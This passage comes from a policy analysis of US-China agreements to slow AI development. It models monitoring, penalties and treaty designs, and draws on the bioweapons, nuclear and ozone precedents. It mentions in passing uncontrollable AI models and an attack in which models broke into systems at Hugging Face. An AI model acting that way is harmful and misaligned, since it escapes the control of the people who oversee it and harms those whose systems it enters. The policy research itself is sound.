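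Beijing may see little urgency in closing the gap. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably believes that it controls its own laboratories and that an uncontrollable model will come from an American company under pressure from competitors and investors. That fits the follower's position in Gan's model, where most of the danger comes from the leader. Holding this belief for long would be risky, because the danger from the follower grows as it catches up.

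American rules could affect what China is willing to do. In a post that observers read as China's terms for talks in September, the state broadcaster CCTV asked why the United States did not first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that American states have already begun to do both. Rules that protect Americans can therefore also show Beijing that Washington is serious, but only if they are public, and the White House's review framework is still secret.

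### Does sharing safety methods help a rival race?

The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on controlling AI models and on alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. It wants the United States to publish some of this work even if China publishes nothing. It argues that a better way to control AI gives a country no lasting advantage if a rival without it causes a disaster that reaches everyone.

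Gan's model supports this, but sharing reduces risk far more when the leader has taken the time to make progress on safety. Suppose the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In a full-speed race, the global risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent. If the leader also takes its longest safe pause, the risk falls from 94 to 47 percent.

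The benefit of sharing a safety method depends on the follower using it, and on the method not also helping the follower build a stronger model. Gains in safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Sheehan's rule of comparing a method's gain in safety with its gain in capability is a sensible filter. It would favour publishing ways to detect deception but withholding a training technique that made models both more obedient and much more capable.

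Even safety methods that add nothing to capability may make governments feel freer to race, because they make AI safer. Gan's model cannot test this because its follower moves at the same speed however safe its systems are, but the RAND example from Abraham and colleagues can illustrate it. In that example, a shared cost of 30 makes the race a stag hunt. If safety research lowers the cost to 10, racing alone becomes worth more than joint restraint, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

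Two countries that were already racing would be better off, each getting 50 instead of 30. Two that were holding back might start to race and each get 50 instead of 60. Neither the United States nor China has stopped its developers, so the first case is closer to their current position. The objection would be stronger if they agreed to a pause, because a safety advance could then tempt either of them to leave it early. Even then, the game would still be a stag hunt if safety research left the shared cost above 20.

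Sharing evidence of danger could raise China's estimate of the harm a loss of control would do, without making it any safer to race. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and what it is doing about it. The Center suggests opening talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. American officials would have to decide how much to explain, since a full account of how the models broke in would also teach people how to hack.

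## What an enforceable agreement has to contain

An agreement to slow down AI has to leave each government with little to gain from cheating and little to fear if the other cheats. Inspectors can achieve this without finding every secret project. If they find one while the other government still has time to respond, the cheating government loses its head start and the other does not fall behind.

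The stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma examples from the sorting test show how much this helps. In both, a state gets 10 by racing while its rival holds back, −5 by holding back alone, and 0 if both race. Joint restraint is worth 13 in the stag hunt and 7 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that whenever inspectors find a breach in time, the other state races too and both end up with 0. Leaving aside what inspections cost, each state should comply only if it is at least this sure that its rival will:

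| Chance of finding a breach in time | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 37% | Complete certainty |
| 50% | 24% | 56% |
| 80% | 8% | 17% |

Even weak inspections help in the stag hunt, because they reduce the harm from misplaced trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state still gains by cheating if inspectors find fewer than 30 percent of breaches in time. Above that rate, the game becomes a stag hunt, and the states need some trust as well as inspections.

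Penalties can deter cheating even when inspectors miss more breaches. If a state that cheats also loses 4 whenever inspectors find its breach, they need to find only 21 percent of breaches to make cheating unprofitable. If they find only 10 percent, the penalty has to be 20, twice what racing alone is worth. Few states could impose a penalty that heavy on a nuclear power.

### How good do the checks have to be?

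Katzke and Futerman expect imperfect checks to be enough because they think the race is a stag hunt. In their view, inspections mainly help build initial trust, which grows as each side sees the other comply. They also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. Satellites can spot huge data centres being built, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence.

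In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think leaders' fear of war might make such strong enforcement unnecessary.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that verification only lets a state see what its rival is doing, while enforcement makes cheating less attractive. They think even small breaches may need a response. If racing is more tempting than they believe, an agreement needs both verification and enforcement.

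Deterring a small breach can require a large penalty when inspectors are unlikely to notice it. Suppose a state in the prisoner's dilemma example could gain 0.5 by training a model slightly larger than the agreement allows, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of noticing. The penalty must be at least 4.5, or nine times the gain, to deter it. The other state could threaten to abandon the agreement, but both states would then lose 7, so the cheat may not believe the threat. Negotiators therefore need to agree on penalties smaller than abandoning the agreement, which a government would be willing to impose.

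The disagreement is mostly about what a government can safely assume. Katzke and Futerman's approach works if each side knows that the other fears a race as much as it does. A government that doubts this is better off planning for a prisoner's dilemma, because checks and penalties that deter a rival tempted to cheat also reassure a frightened one. This does require more expensive and more intrusive inspections.

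For a large breach, the main question is how much of a head start the cheat would gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a condition for two equal rivals. An agreement is stable if:

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < value of keeping the agreement

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state will cheat only if cheating gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56 percent chance is enough. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much but the chance of catastrophe is above one-third, no head start would make cheating worthwhile.

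Aarne and Petrie treat losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, which they acknowledge can make cheating look less attractive than it is. Their condition also shows why a front-runner may refuse to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning without an agreement, and winning is worth 1.5, it should join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The follower could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

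### What monitoring costs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan works out what governments would pay for inspections. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind, and he adds a game in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both pay for it. Each then either pauses or secretly continues. The response window is the time a state has to act before a breach becomes decisive. If inspectors find a secret project within that window, the other country can restart its own programme.

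In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the countries share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing also saves money. Gan chose the values for illustration and says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control.

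Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. To make cheating unprofitable, inspectors need a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project in time. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so the two can cooperate only if inspections that meet this standard reduce each country's payoff by no more than 1.5.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. An inspectorate that takes 31 months on average to find a secret project is good enough, because it has a 32 percent chance of finding one within the first 12. As the pause continues, the follower could catch up sooner, so the inspectors have to work faster:

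| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Once the window falls below 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than 1.5 and both countries would rather race. This happens 18.9 months into the pause.

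The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts in month 24 begins with the same models as one that starts on the first day, but has 16 times the computing power and does its own research four times as fast. The leader's visible lead has not changed, so a government that watches only that lead will miss the growing danger. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would last only 10.9 months.

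Negotiators can make the agreement last longer, or shorten its life by accident:

| Change to the main example | How long cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 months |

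Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer, which raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries can afford more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause is by then so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up, and the game no longer applies.

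These results depend on a temporary lead being valuable. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

Making cheating unprofitable also does not guarantee that no one cheats. A follower that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. To cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. Governments would pay for that much safety only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

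### Why near-equals are harder to hold

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of chips does not. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price the agreement could not start. At half the price, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

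If the two countries are level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation lasts 12.4 months when a cheat needs 12 months of secret progress to gain a decisive lead, but the agreement cannot start when it needs only six. Roussel and colleagues found that equal rivals may be willing to pause together when a follower further behind would not. But Gan's results suggest that equal rivals would be harder to keep to their promise.

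The follower's prospects in a race matter too. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control instead of 50, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. Cooperation would then last 10.8 months.

### When the threat to race is not believable

In Gan's main example, a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1 by restarting its programme and 0.6 by waiting, so the cheating country can expect it to restart. The threat of restarting is weaker if a race is extremely dangerous. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk of catastrophe from his AI development scenario, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

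Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, the leader would be willing to restart the race, so its threat to do so becomes believable. Until then, the countries would have to maintain the pause without an effective threat. But the response window also shrinks during the pause, and at the original price of monitoring, cooperation is possible only until month 10.4.

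If the risk is much lower, such as a 28 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat to respond to a breach by racing is believable from the start. But a pause is then worth so little more than a race that cooperation ends almost at once. The more a government fears a race, the more useful it is to have another response to a breach, such as sanctions.

### When openness threatens security

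In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman discuss, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a different explanation of why states may find monitoring unacceptable. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. For example, while confirming that an army does not have one weapon, they may learn which weapons it does have. A state may prefer an arms race to giving a rival that information.

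Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his game leaves out the secrets a government could lose through inspections. At the start of the pause, the agreement can survive a rise of up to 74 percent in the cost of monitoring. A government would therefore refuse to sign if it valued those secrets at more than about three-quarters of the cost of the inspections themselves.

Katzke and Futerman answer with a later study by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not part of everything a country does. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects could meet both, because such projects need the largest data centres and nobody depends on superintelligence yet. A government could also keep its military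 AI away from the data centres that inspectors visit.

That separation may be difficult in practice because AI companies can use the same chips to serve customers and to train stronger models. An inspector looking for a banned training run may also see commercial or military work. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would be harder if companies could spread training across many sites, but they argue that avoiding a race is so valuable that governments would accept some leaks.

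### Four ways to build an agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has published Plan A, which would slow progress and later pause it. Other researchers propose special AI chips that could help enforce many kinds of agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on threats of sabotage, which need no treaty.

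| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, clusters of chips and some research | Inspectors from member states, and national intelligence agencies | Diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger steps to disrupt the project |
| Plan A | How capable new models may be | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | The cheat risks losing its newest computers |
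| Chips that prove compliance | Whatever the states agree on | The chips, and inspectors who look for tampering | The other side can leave the agreement at once |
| Chips with built-in rules | Computations that break the rules | The same | The chips refuse to run the computation |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's attempt to build superintelligence | Each state's spies | Sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

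**The MIRI draft.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would start at one-hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would prohibit training some existing models again, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

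The draft would also ban some AI research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to build would take only 10²² in a little over four years. A developer would then need no approval to build it, even though the treaty was meant to prevent such models.

This ban would probably be the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

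The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. They would also have to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, another developer would catch up in a couple of years. Members would also keep their chips, so a country that openly left could restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a restart by a decade or more, but it would end the safe uses of AI that the draft agreement tries to protect.

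The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. They would then move the chips to data centres both sides could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. Companies could keep training stronger models, but only up to a limit both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once the models matched the most brilliant humans and use those models for safety research.

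The pause is due to last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that a country that cheats can use its whole national programme. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave a secret project with 1.5 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the project would do its own research at about an eighth of the usual speed. If it could still copy the leader as easily as before, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, by the constant-speed formula. Joint control of new chips would also keep the hidden stock from growing.

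The count would therefore give inspectors more time as well as more evidence. This advantage would last only until better methods and chips let a small hidden cluster train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten cites this limit, and the likelihood that any agreement between rivals will eventually break down, as reasons to finish the work within a few decades.

Plan A also covers the case where a government openly breaks the agreement. Each side's newest computers would be where the other could reach them, so the violator might lose the machines it needed to win a race. Carrying out this threat would not require the other state to start racing, which matters if a race is too dangerous to be a believable response.

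**Hardware-enabled guarantees.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with devices that check how the chips are used. A device could prove to a rival state that the chip had followed the agreed rules up to a certain date, and reveal nothing else. That would largely meet Coe and Vaynman's objection. Other versions would block forbidden computations, or let the chip run only with an authority's permission.

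Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based on proof of compliance to be more stable than one based on built-in rules that make chips refuse banned computations. If a state stops providing proof, its rival can respond immediately. But if it evades built-in rules, its chips are unlocked while its rival's stay locked, which could give it a long head start. Some dangerous computations would also be hard for a chip to detect, because the danger often depends on what people do with the results. Built-in rules do have an important advantage, because if an agreement based only on proof collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unlocked chips and could begin a very fast race the same day.

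Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the devices. The two could design them together, or put one processor from each side in every device and let it work only when both processors agreed. They could also examine one finished device in every thousand. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, the examiners would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Governments would still have to register and inspect older chips that lack the devices.

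**Threatened sabotage.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would watch for signs that a rival's project was close to superintelligence and be ready to disable it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, the attacker would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. If every state expected this response, none would start such a project.

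A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects without trusting the rival or letting in inspectors. The threat also gives the state a way to respond without racing, as the exposed computers in Plan A do. But the rival has to believe the threat, and both sides need the same idea of which projects would provoke an attack. With sabotage alone, each government has to guess what the other will tolerate. A treaty would state the limit and let inspectors settle doubts about it.

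Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last. Sabotage can stop a large data centre but not the steady improvement of methods and chips, which may one day make large data centres unnecessary. The threat could also become more dangerous if AI helped developers fix their security flaws, because hacking might stop working and leave only physical strikes. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to finish a superintelligence might then fire missiles at a data centre and risk nuclear war.

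They do not rule out deterrence, because an unrestricted race could lead to the same war. Deterrence might slow both countries down long enough to negotiate, though repeated threats and attacks could destroy their willingness to negotiate.

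## What past arms and environmental agreements show

No two governments have held each other to a limit on AI development, so evidence about which promises last has to come from other dangers. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own, Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals in parallel without a treaty, and most of the world phased out ozone-depleting chemicals under a treaty backed by the threat of trade restrictions. The sorting test predicts an outcome for each case, as long as the analyst bases the payoffs on what governments said or calculated at the time. An analyst who infers the payoffs from what governments did next can make the test fit any outcome.

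### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The programme had just begun to succeed after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Records at the National Security Archive show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review in April, partly because he expected criticism of the weapons. Nixon let defensive research continue, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

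Nixon said publicly that the effects of germ weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. Advisers also argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, and that American research could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the test's terms, *a* was small because a Soviet lead in germ weapons would not have left the United States defenceless, and *h* included the danger of helping the weapons spread. For Washington this was a harmony, and Nixon did not make his decision conditional on a Soviet one.

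The Biological Weapons Convention came afterwards, opening for signature in April 1972 and entering into force in March 1975. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain had also given up its programme and proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed a separate ban until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

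The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention as it began a huge expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind, and dates its end to the 1990s at the earliest. In May 1990, after a senior Soviet scientist had defected, the United States and Britain confronted Moscow about the programme. Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov, who worked in it, took the official denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true" (CISSM, 2013).

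Restraint therefore served American interests but, as Soviet leaders saw it, not their own. They may have wanted a weapon their rival had given up, as a state in a prisoner's dilemma would. Or they may have believed the Americans were cheating too, which is reason enough to arm in a stag hunt.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. After 1969, American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false stories about a secret American programme, partly through a Soviet general who worked as a double agent. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think these stories may have led the Soviet Union to massively expand its work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

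But a National Defense University paper points out that the scientists and administrators who later described the programme had no clearance for top-level decisions, so they could not say why leaders made them. Soviet public statements are no better a guide. Starting in 1949, Moscow accused the United States of using germ weapons, and Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that every accusation was fabricated.

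If fear drove even part of the Soviet expansion, the United States made a mistake in not doing more to prove that its programme had ended, because Soviet leaders may have needed that proof. This is an easy mistake to make in a harmony. The United States gained from its own restraint whether or not anyone believed in it, so it had little reason to offer proof.

The United States kept to the convention and did not restart its programme when it learned about the Soviet one. The test predicts this for a state whose restraint does not depend on its rival's. This is only weak evidence for the test, because the Cold War was ending by then. Soviet compliance would have required at least inspections, and probably penalties too, but the convention provided for no inspections.

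Decades later, Western officials still have doubts about Russia's compliance. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that a country's ordinary drug and biotechnology industries could support a weapons programme. O'Hanlon sees a similar obstacle to verifying limits on AI, though Katzke and Futerman expect huge data centres to reveal a superintelligence project.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States would act on its own but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar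 cuts eight days later. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts one day apart in January 1992. By comparison, the two countries' START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch finds no other period in which it shrank by so many weapons so quickly. The initiatives do not account for the whole decline, since both countries were also retiring other weapons as the Cold War ended.

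Bush had little to lose because short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose when the Soviet Union's military alliance dissolved, so *k* and *a* were small. He also had a lot to gain from Soviet cuts, because an attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who would control the warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. Gorbachev had reason to share those fears, so his *h* was large. If he had done nothing, the United States could have returned some stored warheads to its ships.

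These payoffs suggest a harmony, but they could also fit a stag hunt in which one side moved first. Two states that choose at the same time have to guess what the other will do, but if one visibly holds back first, the other no longer has to guess. In the sorting test's stag hunt, the second state then gets 13 by following and 10 by racing, so it follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 7 by following and 10 by racing, so it races, and the first state is worse off for having held back. Gorbachev's reply is therefore evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits both a harmony and a stag hunt.

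The drawback of moving so quickly was that neither side had to let in inspectors or declare how many warheads it had destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had kept some ground-force warheads it had promised to eliminate, and Russia answered that it had made a goodwill gesture and accepted no obligation. In 2018 the United States announced plans for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. In 2023 Russia said it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

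A treaty might not have prevented this. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter (2018) described the whole system of US-Russian nuclear reductions as unravelling, and warned that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles might collapse as each side accused the other of violations. The United States left that treaty the following year, even though it was legally binding and inspectors from each side had for years visited the other's missile sites.

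In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so neither would have been helpless if the other had cheated. If Hunter Ash is right, a country that gives up building AGI has no such protection. A country with a lead could still go first with a small step, such as a two-week pause, and resume if its rival did not respond.

### The Montreal Protocol

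The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. A 1988 government analysis cited by Barrett estimated the American benefit at 65 times the cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States enthusiastically supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because cost-benefit analysis of purely domestic effects favored the first but not the second. Daniel Magraw replied that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable, but even if the American analysis had overstated the benefits of cutting CFCs sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

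Cutting CFCs was therefore in the United States' own interest whatever other countries did, and it needed a treaty mainly to influence them. Some saw little reason to help, including India, which was planning to make and use more CFCs.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) explains how the protocol changed such countries' incentives. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Since 1990, rich members have also paid poorer members' additional costs of complying, contributing more than $2.5 billion by 2009.

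Suppose, for illustration, that phasing out CFCs costs a poor country 5 and brings it health benefits worth 1, while a trade ban would cost it 3 if it stayed out. It benefits from other countries' cuts either way, so these drop out of the comparison:

| Incentives | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| Trade ban | −4 | −3 |
| Payment of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | −3 |

The ban alone would not persuade this country to join, but with the ban in place it would join for a payment of just over 1. Rich countries could therefore have paid much less than the full cost. Barrett thinks paying the full cost made the threat legitimate, because a country that joined was no worse off than before.

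The threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty was credible because members would have had their own reasons to carry it out. If those countries could sell CFC products freely, production would move there and members would lose business. Members never had to impose the restrictions, so it is hard to say how much the threat achieved. The best evidence is India's decision to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and rich countries had promised to help pay for the phase-out. The case does not show which incentive mattered more.

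The Kyoto Protocol was legally binding too, but it had no effective penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. It could avoid this by refusing to take part in that period unless it received a generous new target. Making the penalty binding also required an amendment, which would apply only to countries that ratified it. By 2006, Canada's emissions were 28 percent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it.

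Barrett concludes that negotiators should work out which obligations they can enforce before deciding what to ask for. He would deal with individual gases and industries separately, much as governments could agree on AI testing without waiting for agreement on a slowdown. But he does not expect the Montreal Protocol's design to work everywhere. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. He thinks strong trade restrictions might be neither credible nor legitimate in a broad climate treaty.

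Cheating on CFCs also leaves other countries plenty of time to respond. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The delay in detection did some damage to the ozone layer, but it did not give China a decisive advantage. In Gan's main example of an AI pause, the follower needs at most 12 months to catch up, so a monitoring system that took six years to detect a breach would be useless.

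### What high compliance proves

Some scholars draw a more hopeful lesson from treaties like the Montreal Protocol. They argue that states generally keep their agreements for reasons that have little to do with punishment, and that most breaches result from unclear rules, a lack of means, or economic and social changes that governments cannot control. They would therefore clarify the rules, help struggling states comply, and make every state's conduct more visible. Montreal's procedure for members that break the rules largely takes this approach. The World Bank describes it as focused on helping them return to compliance, with the loss of treaty rights only in extreme cases.

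Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but dispute what it proves, because governments tend to avoid treaties that they expect members to break. They imagine a school official who finds that orchestras in her district make few mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras now play easier music.

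They think the important feature of a treaty is its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

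Cold War arms agreements give their argument some support:

| Agreement | What it required |
|---|---|
| SALT interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for land-based long-range missiles, with room for more submarine missiles |
| SALT II, 1979 | Fewer launchers and bombers, but room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | The elimination of a whole class of missiles |
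| START, 1991 | About 30 percent fewer launchers and bombers, and 40 percent fewer warheads |

The first two agreements required little, but the last two required a great deal and had no formal penalties, so they look like counterexamples. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have kept. That is a fair point about START, but the two countries signed the 1987 treaty four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Even without formal penalties, each side could also have responded to cheating by rebuilding its missiles.

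They also count Montreal as a shallow agreement. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the treaty, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it mainly formalized what polluters were already prepared to do. Barrett himself wrote in 1994 that it might have added little to what countries would have done separately. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion.

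The disagreement may be partly about timing and partly about which countries to count. The early cuts are mainly evidence about countries like the United States, which gained by acting alone. Payments began later, and India joined later still. A treaty can require little change from one member and a lot from another, so an average compliance rate can mislead. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention never had a weapons programme to give up, so we can't infer from their compliance how the Soviet Union behaved.

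Downs and colleagues accept that deep cooperation can last without much enforcement if states' underlying incentives change. They think that new technology, shifting prices, new ideas and domestic political change have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The nuclear cuts of 1991 fit that description well, but governments cannot count on such a change happening when they need it.

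Where countries are still tempted to cheat, detecting violations has to lead to some response. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and several members broke it. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of or suspected.

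Rules on oil tankers worked better once governments inspected ships' equipment rather than their discharges and could detain ships that broke the rules. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. A port could refuse to let a ship leave without the right certificate, and each day of delay cost its owner about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

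## What the United States and China have agreed so far

If the sorting test is right, the United States and China should reach understandings first on threats that need little enforcement, and have the most trouble agreeing on the pace of AI development. Between May 2024 and November 2026, officials announced four understandings on AI. None is a treaty or gives either side a way to check what the other does.

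| Date | Subject | Form | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI risks and export controls | Talks in Geneva, no agreement | Deadlock over trading chips for safety |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmation by both leaders | Harmony |
| May 2026 | Keeping advanced models from non-state actors | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent, while China confirmed only a dialogue | Harmony, up to a point |
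| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate official summaries | Stag hunt with almost no temptation to defect |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Harmony for major operations, prisoner's dilemma in combat |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They made little progress because they had come to discuss different things. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. The Chinese officials wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to Scott Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously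 Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

The United States refused to trade advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety. It preferred no deal to that one, so the two sides were in a deadlock over the exchange. That deadlock is weak evidence about whether they could have agreed on safety alone.

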